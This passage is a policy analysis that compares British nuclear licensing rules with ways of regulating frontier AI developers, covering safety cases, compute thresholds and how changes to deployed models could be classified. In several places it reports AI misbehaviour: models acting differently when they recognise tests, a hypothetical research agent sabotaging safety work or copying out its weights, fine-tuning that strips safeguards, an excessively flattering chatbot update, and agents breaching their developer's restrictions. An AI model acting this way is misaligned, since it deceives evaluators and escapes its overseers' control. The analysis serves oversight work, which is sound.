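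## Broad goals or fixed rules, and who can judge what is adequate

A law on frontier AI could set developers a goal, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and leave the method to them. Most conditions in British nuclear site licences work this way. The law could instead set exact rules about which tests a developer must run and which results would block a release. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving, where a speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

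### Principles first, rules later

With a precise rule, a company knows beforehand whether it complies, an inspector can check easily, and every company faces the same requirement. But whoever writes the rule must already know what reduces the danger. If they guess wrong, or the technology changes, the rule will burden harmless work and miss dangerous work. A company can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

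Principles suit a regulator who can't yet say what good practice looks like. The company has to work out a method and has a reason to invent a better one. The disadvantage is uncertainty. An inspector must judge each case separately, which costs more and leaves room for bias. After an accident, it may also be unclear whether the company or the regulator should have known better.

Schuett and colleagues would decide separately for each requirement how specific it should be. They ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what reduces it, how much companies need certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. They apply these questions to nine safety practices. The law could already set fixed rules for what developers report about a model, because officials can list the categories of information.

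Rules that require a particular method of preventing misuse would become outdated. For several years, developers taught models to refuse dangerous requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. By 2024, some researchers were getting promising results by altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally. A rule that required the older method would have discouraged work on the newer one. A standards body could instead specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round its safeguards.

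The chapter recommends starting with broad principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. To monitor developers, a regulator might require a safety case before each deployment, use independent evaluators, or even station officials permanently in developers' offices. More requirements would become rules as good practice emerged and the regulator learned. The chapter takes no position on whether developers should need a licence.

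This advice depends on seven assumptions. Some are hard to dispute, such as that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators know less than developers. Another is that developers' interests differ from the public's, which Schuett and colleagues admit could favour either approach. A company that cares too little about safety will interpret a principle in its own favour, but it will also look for gaps in a rule.

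The most important assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is probably true, because finding a fault in a plan is usually easier than writing the plan. But regulators could still be bad at both judging practices and writing rules.

American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and operators found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the American military had developed the technology first, whereas in AI the companies have most of the expertise.

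Fingleton found that British licensees seldom use their freedom to choose their own methods, so a system based on broad goals may move towards fixed rules without anyone deciding that it should. If an AI regulator published examples of good safety frameworks, every developer might soon copy them, including developers whose models needed something different.

### How a computing threshold ages

Several AI laws already contain one precise number, a threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that American rules on investment abroad also use training compute thresholds.

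A fixed threshold for training compute is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how many chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long, so two people who do the calculation honestly should get similar answers. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

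Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, a developer would need only 10^25 after about two years at the slowest rate, or after about seven months at the fastest. Even the slowest rate is faster than the one Narayanan and Kapoor cited for image classifiers.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts. None of the thresholds the paper compares counts the computing power used to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two more ways to stay below a threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger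 one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models. As the largest training runs keep growing, more models exceed 10^25 operations without being near the frontier. A regulator that lowers the threshold to catch efficient dangerous models will cover even more ordinary ones, while raising it to exempt ordinary models will miss more of the dangerous ones.

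*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a better measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. With equal weights, a developer that used a tenth of the training compute and ten times the running compute would get the same score. This would close the most obvious gap, but the rule would be harder to apply because a developer knows how much compute it used for training, while customers may run the model for much longer than the developer expected.

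A compute threshold is therefore much more useful for deciding whom to regulate than for measuring safety. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful first screen. British nuclear law uses a number in the same way for stores of radioactive matter, and ONR can update that number without new legislation because it chose the number itself. The European Commission can also amend the AI Act's threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In California, officials can only recommend each year that the legislature change the state's threshold.

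Updating the number won't help forever. *The Closing Window* warns that if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, governing AI through computing power would probably become impossible.

### What makes "adequate" enforceable

ONR can enforce a word as vague as "adequate" partly because each licensee has to explain in a written safety case why its plant is safe. LC 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, such as who writes them and who checks them, and ONR can demand copies of the cases. LC 23 requires the safety case itself to be adequate.

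Suppose an operator claims in its safety case that its reactor will stay cool if the main pumps fail. It might argue that either of two backup pumps can cool the reactor alone and that no single fault would disable both. Its evidence could be pump tests, wiring diagrams and calculations of how fast the core heats up. An inspector who disagrees can challenge a particular step, for instance by finding that both backup pumps draw power through the same cable.

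ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its main guide for inspectors, describes what they should expect from a company's safety case. The company should state where it is uncertain and add a safety margin to compensate. The people who run the plant should be able to understand and use the safety case. If AI has substantially influenced the content, the company should say so, which partly addresses Guerra and Khlaaf's concern about automatically written safety cases.

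ONR also wants shorter documents. Colin Tait, an ONR deputy director, says in the regulator's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that new guidance should return the safety case to its original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk.

LC 15 requires the licensee to review its safety cases periodically, and ONR can order a review of a specific subject by a set date. The licensee normally carries out a full review every ten years. It covers accidents elsewhere, new research, the ageing of the plant, and changes outside the plant, such as the effect of a warmer climate on the risk of flooding.

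Inspectors then need a standard for judging the safety case. The assessment principles describe what ONR usually regards as good practice, but most aren't legal requirements. A company may do something else if it can show the result is equally safe. Companies therefore get some of the certainty of rules, since they can follow accepted practice and expect approval, and some of the freedom of principles.

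The draft also contains numbers, which tell inspectors where to concentrate.

| Risk | ONR treats anything above this as unacceptable | Below this, inspectors should not ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| An accident kills a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents at the site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
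| Radiation dose to a person off the site in normal operation | 1 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year (0.02 in the current edition) |

The figures for 100 or more deaths include people who die of cancer years later. A site operating exactly at the upper limit for 60 years would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of such an accident in that time. Operators estimate these chances by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to calculate how often a particular series of failures would lead to a disaster.

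None of these figures replaces the legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An old plant above the upper limit may keep operating for a while if its operator shows that it can't reasonably do more in the short term and has a clear plan to improve. Otherwise inspectors should consider shutting it down or restricting it.

The change in the last row responds to the problem Fingleton described of companies treating 0.02 mSv as a target. ONR (2026) says the new figures guide where it spends its own time and aren't targets for companies. But the new figure of 0.1 mSv a year is harder to justify by the old reasoning. At ONR's assumed cancer risk of 5% per sievert, it gives a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of death, five times the level that official guidance calls broadly acceptable. ONR defends the figure by citing the doses people might receive around nuclear sites and how accurately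 those doses can be measured. It plans to revise its risk figures again after a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk reports.

The word "adequate" also lets ONR ask for less where the hazard is smaller. ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* covers companies that typically need fewer than 50 people for nuclear safety. LC 14 applies to them too, but their safety case procedures can be simpler than a large power station's. An AI law could likewise apply one set of conditions to both a company with a single modest model and a company with several frontier models.

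### How much of this exists for AI

AI developers already review their safety work more often than nuclear companies do. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, and Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. A ten-year interval would be too long for a model that might be obsolete within a year.

AI developers have some accepted good practice. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have adopted similar ones. An inspector could reasonably ask a developer why it had none. But these classifiers address only one kind of misuse, and a developer would also need to show that its models won't escape its control.

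Safety cases for AI are still mostly research proposals. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but developers can't use it once their models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

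*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, published in 2025 by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The developer would then have to show that the agent has learned to debate well, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate a few errors. The paper lists problems that researchers would have to solve before this argument was convincing.

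ONR has some experience with AI safety cases, but on an easier problem. In a trial with the Environment Agency, experts drafted outline safety cases for two uses of AI on nuclear sites. ONR (2024) says that where ordinary safety measures can control the risk, a licensee need only show that a failure of the AI couldn't cause harm, without explaining in detail how the AI works. At that time no civil nuclear site used AI for a critical safety or security function. A frontier developer often has no equivalent of these ordinary safety measures, so its safety case has to cover the model itself in much more detail.

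The European code of practice is the closest equivalent to ONR's assessment principles, but under it each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. AI regulation also has nothing like ONR's figures for large accidents. California's law defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be. Such a limit would be hard to enforce anyway, because nobody has reliable failure rates for the parts of a model.

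The evidence is probably the weakest part of this approach. Anthropic writes that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, since someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still fail to make one. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

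Models may also behave differently during a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not yet as well as people. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would produce the same misleading result as Volkswagen's cars, even if its developer did not intend it.

When evidence is ambiguous, a nuclear licensee still has to demonstrate safety and can't rely on the absence of proof that its plant is dangerous. ONR's draft also lets inspectors focus on how bad an accident could be when nobody can say how likely it is. If an AI regulator did the same, Anthropic's biology results would count as a gap in the safety case, which the company would have to close with stronger safeguards or limits on use. Anthropic says it added the relevant safeguards in such cases, but it did so by choice.

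This approach would have serious drawbacks if the regulator treated every uncertainty as a reason to refuse a license. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never help someone do serious harm. An AI regulator would therefore have to say how much uncertainty it would accept for each kind of harm, even if it couldn't express that limit as a probability.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

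In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy was partly modelled on the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

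On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Anthropic said it had expected clear capability levels that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards, it added, might be impossible for one company to build alone, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

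The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes it as saying that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive made the same point about competitors more bluntly to Time, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

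The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

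Under a licence like the British one, the regulator could have required Anthropic to submit the pause commitment for approval, and Anthropic then couldn't have changed it without the regulator's agreement. Without that requirement, Anthropic could have made the change itself, but the regulator could still have judged the new version inadequate. California's law gives officials neither power, so Anthropic only had to publish the change and its reasons, which it did.

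A licence would also have weakened Anthropic's argument about competitors. The regulator could have required the same commitment from every developer it licensed, so a careful company would have lost less by keeping it, though foreign developers outside the regulator's reach would still have been a problem. The other reasons would have remained. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached the level that triggers a pause, a regulator might reasonably agree to change the trigger. It could insist on a replacement that people could check, such as a pause whenever the developer can no longer show that the risk is low.

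Requiring approval for changes causes delays when procedures need frequent revision. Anthropic published three more versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. If a regulator had needed to approve every change and had taken three months over each, the company would have spent much of the year waiting. A better approach, which ONR's conditions already allow, would be to require approval only for changes to the few promises that matter most, such as when the company must stop and who inside it decides, and let the company revise the rest.

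### What the regulator would need to know

A regulator can't hold a company to "adequate" arrangements unless it can recognise inadequate ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious place to look for that ability. It receives £66 million each financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer previously led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and a research director have worked at leading laboratories or universities. By comparison, ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) sets a budget of £110.8 million. ONR employs several hundred people and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates.

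AISI's budget is about 60% of ONR's, though it would have far fewer companies to watch. ONR has roughly £3 million for each of its 35 or so licensed sites. If AISI divided its budget among six frontier developers, it would have £11 million for each. The comparison is rough, because ONR also regulates nuclear security and the transport of radioactive material, while AISI spends much of its money on research. But it suggests that Britain could afford to regulate a handful of AI developers at least as closely as it regulates nuclear sites.

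Funding alone does not make AISI a regulator. Its staff specialise in testing and studying models, but an inspector also has to examine a company's security, management and decisions, and write findings that will survive a challenge in court. ONR has had decades to develop those skills, yet it still lists skills shortages and insufficient funding among the main risks to its plans. Its budget rose by only £0.1 million this year, while ministers want it to approve more projects faster.

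Recruitment would also be difficult. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies can pay researchers much more than other research institutions can. Hiring developers' former staff is the quickest way to get expertise, but they may hope to return or may share their old employers' assumptions. Developers could fund the regulator through charges, as nuclear companies do, which would help with salaries. Parliament would then have to make sure a developer couldn't cut the regulator's income by threatening to leave the country.

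Schuett and colleagues think a regulator should eventually be able to decide whether a safety case is good enough without depending on outside experts. To do that for a frontier developer, it would need staff who could repeat the company's most important tests and design others the company hadn't thought of. It would also need security specialists who could try to steal the weights, and managers who had run large engineering projects and knew how deadlines affect safety decisions. It would need enough of these people to finish the review before the model was out of date.

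Before granting any licences, a government could test whether its regulator's staff can judge what is adequate. It could ask developers for safety cases covering models they had already released, have independent experts plant serious errors in some of them, and see how many the staff found in a month. If the staff missed most of the errors, a requirement for "adequate" arrangements would give the public little protection. The government would then do better to start with a few precise rules that less expert inspectors could enforce, such as a duty to report incidents.

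## Controlling changes to models that are updated all the time

A safety case describes a system at the time the case was written. A reactor may stay much the same for years, but a developer can alter a chatbot every week. An AI licence would therefore need a way to decide which changes require a new safety assessment. Nuclear licensees make the equivalent decision about changes to their plant under Licence Condition 22 (LC 22).

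### What LC 22 requires

LC 22 covers any modification or experiment on existing plant or processes that may affect safety. As with construction, the licensee must divide the work into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before any stage begins. The licensee's arrangements must also classify each change by its safety significance and require documents that justify the change's safety, which go to ONR where appropriate. ONR can order the work to stop, and it then can't restart without ONR's consent.

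LC 1 defines a modification broadly, as "any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", including repairs and replacements. A company therefore makes a modification when it replaces a worn pump, or when it rewrites its safety case without changing the plant. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and scheduled maintenance. ONR's *LC22*, an April 2026 guide for inspectors, says the condition also covers temporary changes, safety-related software and workarounds by operators.

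ONR can't examine all of these, so it relies on the licensee's classification to pick out the important ones. The guide describes four categories a licensee might use.

| Category | What a badly planned or badly executed change could do | ONR's usual role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Substantially increase radiological risk, for example with a dose above 5 mSv off the site | Approves it beforehand |
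| 2 or B | Cause a significant but less serious increase in the hazard, mainly on the site | Receives notice |
| 3 or C | Cause no significant increase in risk | Normally none |
| 4 or D | Nothing that affects nuclear safety | None |

A change also belongs in the top category if it would significantly alter the principles behind the safety case. Otherwise the category depends on the worst result the change could cause, normally assuming that no safety system intervenes. Fitting a new valve, even if the work is routine, needs a high category if the wrong valve could drain the cooling water. The licensee can sometimes take limited credit for a proven safety system if the change clearly doesn't affect it.

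A licensee can save itself work by putting a modification in a low category. Inspectors therefore sample its open modifications and check their categories. They also look for large changes that the licensee has improperly split into small ones. The licensee must keep a register of current and planned modifications, which helps prevent two teams from making conflicting changes to the same equipment.

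### What changes in a deployed AI system

A developer can alter an AI system in at least seven ways without training a new base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training:

- further training, for instance on new data or on users' ratings
- system instructions, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation
- safety filters, such as the classifiers that Anthropic uses
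- tools and permissions, such as access to a web browser or a company's files
- memory of earlier conversations
- computing power per answer, which determines how long the model can reason
- agent software, which runs the model repeatedly so that it can work through a long task

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) divides changes to AI systems into those affecting the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation (for example, who oversees the system). CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. On nuclear sites, Licence Condition 36 covers organisational changes.

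Some of these changes can make a model much more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained an existing base model further, by trial and error, on problems with answers that a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. When it attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. DeepSeek later published figures showing that the extra training had used about 4% as much chip time as training the base model.

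Agent software can matter as much. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on real faults in open-source software. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and had to answer directly, and the same model fixed 12.5% when it had an interface for searching, editing and running the code. Tom Davidson and colleagues had surveyed techniques of this kind in 2023 and estimated that most improved test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

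These models are now obsolete, and the tests measured useful skills rather than dangerous ones. But the base model stayed the same in the DeepSeek and GPT-4 comparisons, so they show how much a regulator could miss by examining only new base models.

### Six changes sorted by their worst result

The table below applies ONR's method to a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. The classes and approvers are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

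| Change | Worst result if the developer misjudged it | Class | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax a biology filter that keeps blocking genuine researchers | The model helps somebody make a pathogen | A | The regulator, after the company's safety committee has advised |
| Let an internal research agent run experiments overnight without supervision | The agent sabotages safety research or copies the model's weights to an outside computer | A | The regulator, after the company's safety committee has advised |
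| Train the chatbot on users' ratings to make it friendlier | It encourages many vulnerable users in delusions or self-harm | B | An independent safety team in the company, which notifies the regulator |
| Let the chatbot remember earlier conversations | It reveals private information, or keeps following a malicious instruction from a web page | B | An independent safety team in the company, which notifies the regulator |
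| Tell the chatbot to give shorter answers | It leaves out useful warnings | C | A trained reviewer from another team |
| Reword the message that users see when the service is busy | A few users are confused | D | The engineer's own team, which records it |

The regulator would decide on two of the six changes and hear about two more. The amount of engineering a change requires is a poor guide to its class. Relaxing the filter might mean altering a single number, while adding memory could take months. In a similar example from CERRE, an employer lowers the score that job applicants need to be shortlisted, which may change the risk even though nobody has touched the code or the training data.

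The same change may also belong in a different class for a different model. Allowing ten times more computing power per answer might be class C for a weak model, but class A for one that narrowly failed a test of dangerous capability.

If AI developers had to assume, as ONR does, that no safety system intervenes, they would have to put nearly every change in class A. Even an instruction to give shorter answers could conceivably make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Nuclear engineers have an easier task because physical barriers and distance limit what most changes can do, so a mistake in the site canteen, for example, can't cause a meltdown.

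Under the exception for proven safety systems, the developer could use class C for the new instruction if a separate program filters dangerous biology and the instruction doesn't affect that program. It couldn't use the exception when changing the filter itself. A developer without reliable, independent safeguards would have to send many more changes to the regulator, which would give it a good reason to build some.

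### When developers test again

Developers already have rules for when to repeat their safety tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that accounts for improvements in methods, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar techniques had accumulated. The 2026 policy relies more on risk reports. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training.

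Assessments on a fixed schedule are useful because they cover small changes that nobody thought important. But a dangerous change made the day after one assessment could be in use for months before the next.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer to LC 22. It calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers train the model further, means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. However, the company itself decides whether a change meets this test, and no inspector samples the changes it judged too small.

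Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should choose and justify their own trigger points for quick tests. A trigger can depend on time, training compute, computing power per answer, the number of users or the tools available to the model. Companies must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if later changes seriously undermine their argument that the risks are acceptable.

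The British offshore oil and gas industry has a similar test with a stronger consequence. According to OEUK, its trade body, an operator can't make a "material change" until the regulator has accepted a revised safety case. Under official guidance, a change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. OEUK acknowledges that this can be hard to judge, even for equipment with well-understood physics.

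### The European tests for a modified product

European law has two further tests, neither of which classifies changes the way LC 22 does. One determines when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

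If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original training took and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that knew this could use up to 10^26 before becoming a provider, but one that couldn't find out would reach its threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth as much.

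The one-third test is simple and protects small firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most modifications will fall below the threshold, and that a company whose modification exceeds it need only document its own changes and training data. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. But the test would miss some important changes. A company that improved somebody else's model with as little compute as DeepSeek used to improve its own would probably remain far below a third. Adding new tools and agent software may need no training compute.

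Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a developer's changes to its own model never create a new model. Everything after the start of the large initial training run counts as part of the same model's life, and the developer must keep assessing systemic risk throughout. This stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming an old model, but it doesn't identify which updates deserve extra attention. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

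The other test applies to AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical care. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the initial assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

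This test works best when the first assessment covered a specific purpose. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't altered the model. CERRE finds the position much less clear if staff merely start using a general assistant to compare candidates. Nobody assessed the assistant for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline for judging the change.

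### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA lets the makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to sell the device. The company can then make the listed changes without applying again.

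For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might let the company retrain it for new types of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that found only 93% would need a new submission, and so would a change that wasn't in the plan. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices.

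An AI regulator could use the same method for safety filters, letting a developer update a filter at any time provided the new version blocked at least as many dangerous requests as the approved one in a test that the regulator kept secret. This would matter most when users have found a way round a filter, because waiting three months for consent to repair it would be more dangerous than an imperfect repair. LC 22 arrangements can likewise allow a rapid review of urgent temporary changes, with time limits to make sure they are later removed or justified.

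Pre-agreed plans work less well for changes meant to make a general-purpose model more capable. A stroke detector has one main task and a known set of errors to measure, but training a general-purpose model to write better software may also make it better at hacking. A plan that specified only "improved coding" would therefore give the regulator no useful limit.

### Can anyone predict what a small change will do?

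All these schemes depend on somebody judging a change before knowing its full effects. Critics can fairly object that AI developers don't understand their models well enough to do this, and good experimental evidence supports the objection.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own training service to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model's answers then sometimes praised violence or called for AI to enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did.

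Changes can also interact. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery.

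The interaction may even involve another company's product. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic and set alarms on the ward. The supplier of the first program improves it under an approved change plan. The other two programs may now perform worse, even though nobody has altered them, because their suppliers tested them with the old estimates. A nuclear licensee can check for such effects across its own site, but the developer of a popular model can't inspect every product that depends on it.

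This evidence rules out a system in which engineers classify a change by intuition and then release it, but it is a weaker objection to one in which they must also test the result. Betley and colleagues found the strange behaviour by asking the model ordinary questions, which a developer could do automatically after every round of training. The change's provisional class could determine the minimum tests, and an unexpected result would move it into a higher class. But this system wouldn't have caught the flattering update, because OpenAI wasn't testing for flattery.

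A limit on cumulative change would deal with gradual drift. Suppose each update makes an agent 3% more likely to succeed at a dangerous task. No single update looks alarming, but 24 of them would double its chance of success. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last fully assessed one, as well as with the version from the week before. Once the difference from the assessed version passed a set limit, the next change would go into class A, however small it was. The limit would have to apply separately to each of several dangerous abilities, because an average across them could hide a sharp rise in one.

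Staged rollout gives the developer a chance to find problems while few people can be harmed. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on using AI in nuclear plants, similarly suggests that it may be appropriate to add protective measures during early operation, until people understand the new system's risks better. Software changes are also easier to reverse than changes to a concrete structure, since a developer can usually restore the previous version within hours.

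But a small trial is likely to miss rare disasters. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a trial of 100,000 conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including one. Under LC 22 the trial would also count as an experiment, so the company would have to classify it and justify its safety first. European law exempts most testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE finds it unclear how this applies when developers try new versions on some of their users.

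A regulator could measure how well a developer predicts the effects of its changes. Before each class B or C change, the developer would record how it expected the change to affect results on a fixed set of tests, and inspectors would later compare those forecasts with the outcomes. A developer whose forecasts were usually right could keep classifying most changes itself. If its forecasts were often wrong, the regulator could require it to move whole types of change up a class until they improved.

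## Operating limits for AI models and agents

Nuclear licensees must run their plants within set limits and conditions, known as operating rules. These rules address dangers that a change procedure doesn't, because a system can become unsafe even when nobody has changed it. A reactor can run too hot without a design change, and an AI agent can get onto a forbidden network without being retrained. AI developers have begun to publish similar limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through several of the company's own restrictions.

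### From the safety case to written instructions

LC 23 requires the licensee's safety case to identify the limits necessary for safety, and the licensee must stay within them at all times. If the person supervising an operation sees a sign that it may be unsafe, they must tell the licensee immediately. The licensee must then act, investigate and report. ONR can require that particular rules have its approval, and it can agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily.

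LC 24 requires written instructions for any operation that may affect safety, including the steps staff must take to stay within the limits. LC 27 forbids running, inspecting, maintaining or testing a plant unless its safety mechanisms are working.

ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for inspectors, uses a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, to show the difference between an operating rule and an instruction. The maximum number of canisters allowed inside is an operating rule, and the procedure for moving them in and out is an instruction.

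The guide also shows how to build in a margin, so that several things must go wrong before the safety limit is exceeded. If analysis shows that four canisters are safe together but can't show that five are, the safety limit is four. Safety measures should prevent more than two from being present, and the rule for normal work allows only one, unless the work needs more.

ONR expects operators to be able to measure whatever a rule limits. Inspectors should also question rules that managers have introduced without support from the safety case.

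### One reactor limit, from physics to instruction

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses water to cool its fuel. Small steam bubbles on the fuel's metal cladding help to remove heat. If the cladding gets too hot for the surrounding conditions, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the cladding, which can then overheat and fail. Engineers know from experiments roughly what heat flow causes this, and they require the actual heat flow to stay below that level by a set ratio.

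Analysts then calculate what would happen in events such as a loss of coolant flow or a control rod dropping into the core. NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.4.1, RCS Pressure, Temperature, and Flow DNB Limits* (2014) gives the resulting limits for the American version of the plant. The water's pressure must be high enough, its average temperature low enough, and its flow at least 301,670 gallons a minute, or about 19 cubic metres a second. The analysis shows that if the reactor is within those limits when an event begins, the cladding keeps its margin throughout.

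The limits operators use include an allowance for measurement error. Flow has a separate limit for each of two measurement methods, because their errors differ. Staff must also calibrate the flow instruments every 24 months.

When the reactor is at power, operators check its pressure, temperature and flow every 12 hours. If the pressure or temperature is outside its limit, they have two hours to correct it and, if they fail, six more to reduce the reactor to very low power. They can't adjust the flow, so if it is too low they must cut power. A separate system shuts the reactor down automatically if conditions get much worse.

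British power stations have generally adopted this American format, which can also allow for equipment that is out of service. In ONR's example, a reactor that normally needs four emergency pumps might run with three for 24 hours, or with two for a shorter time, before it has to shut down.

### Equivalent limits for AI

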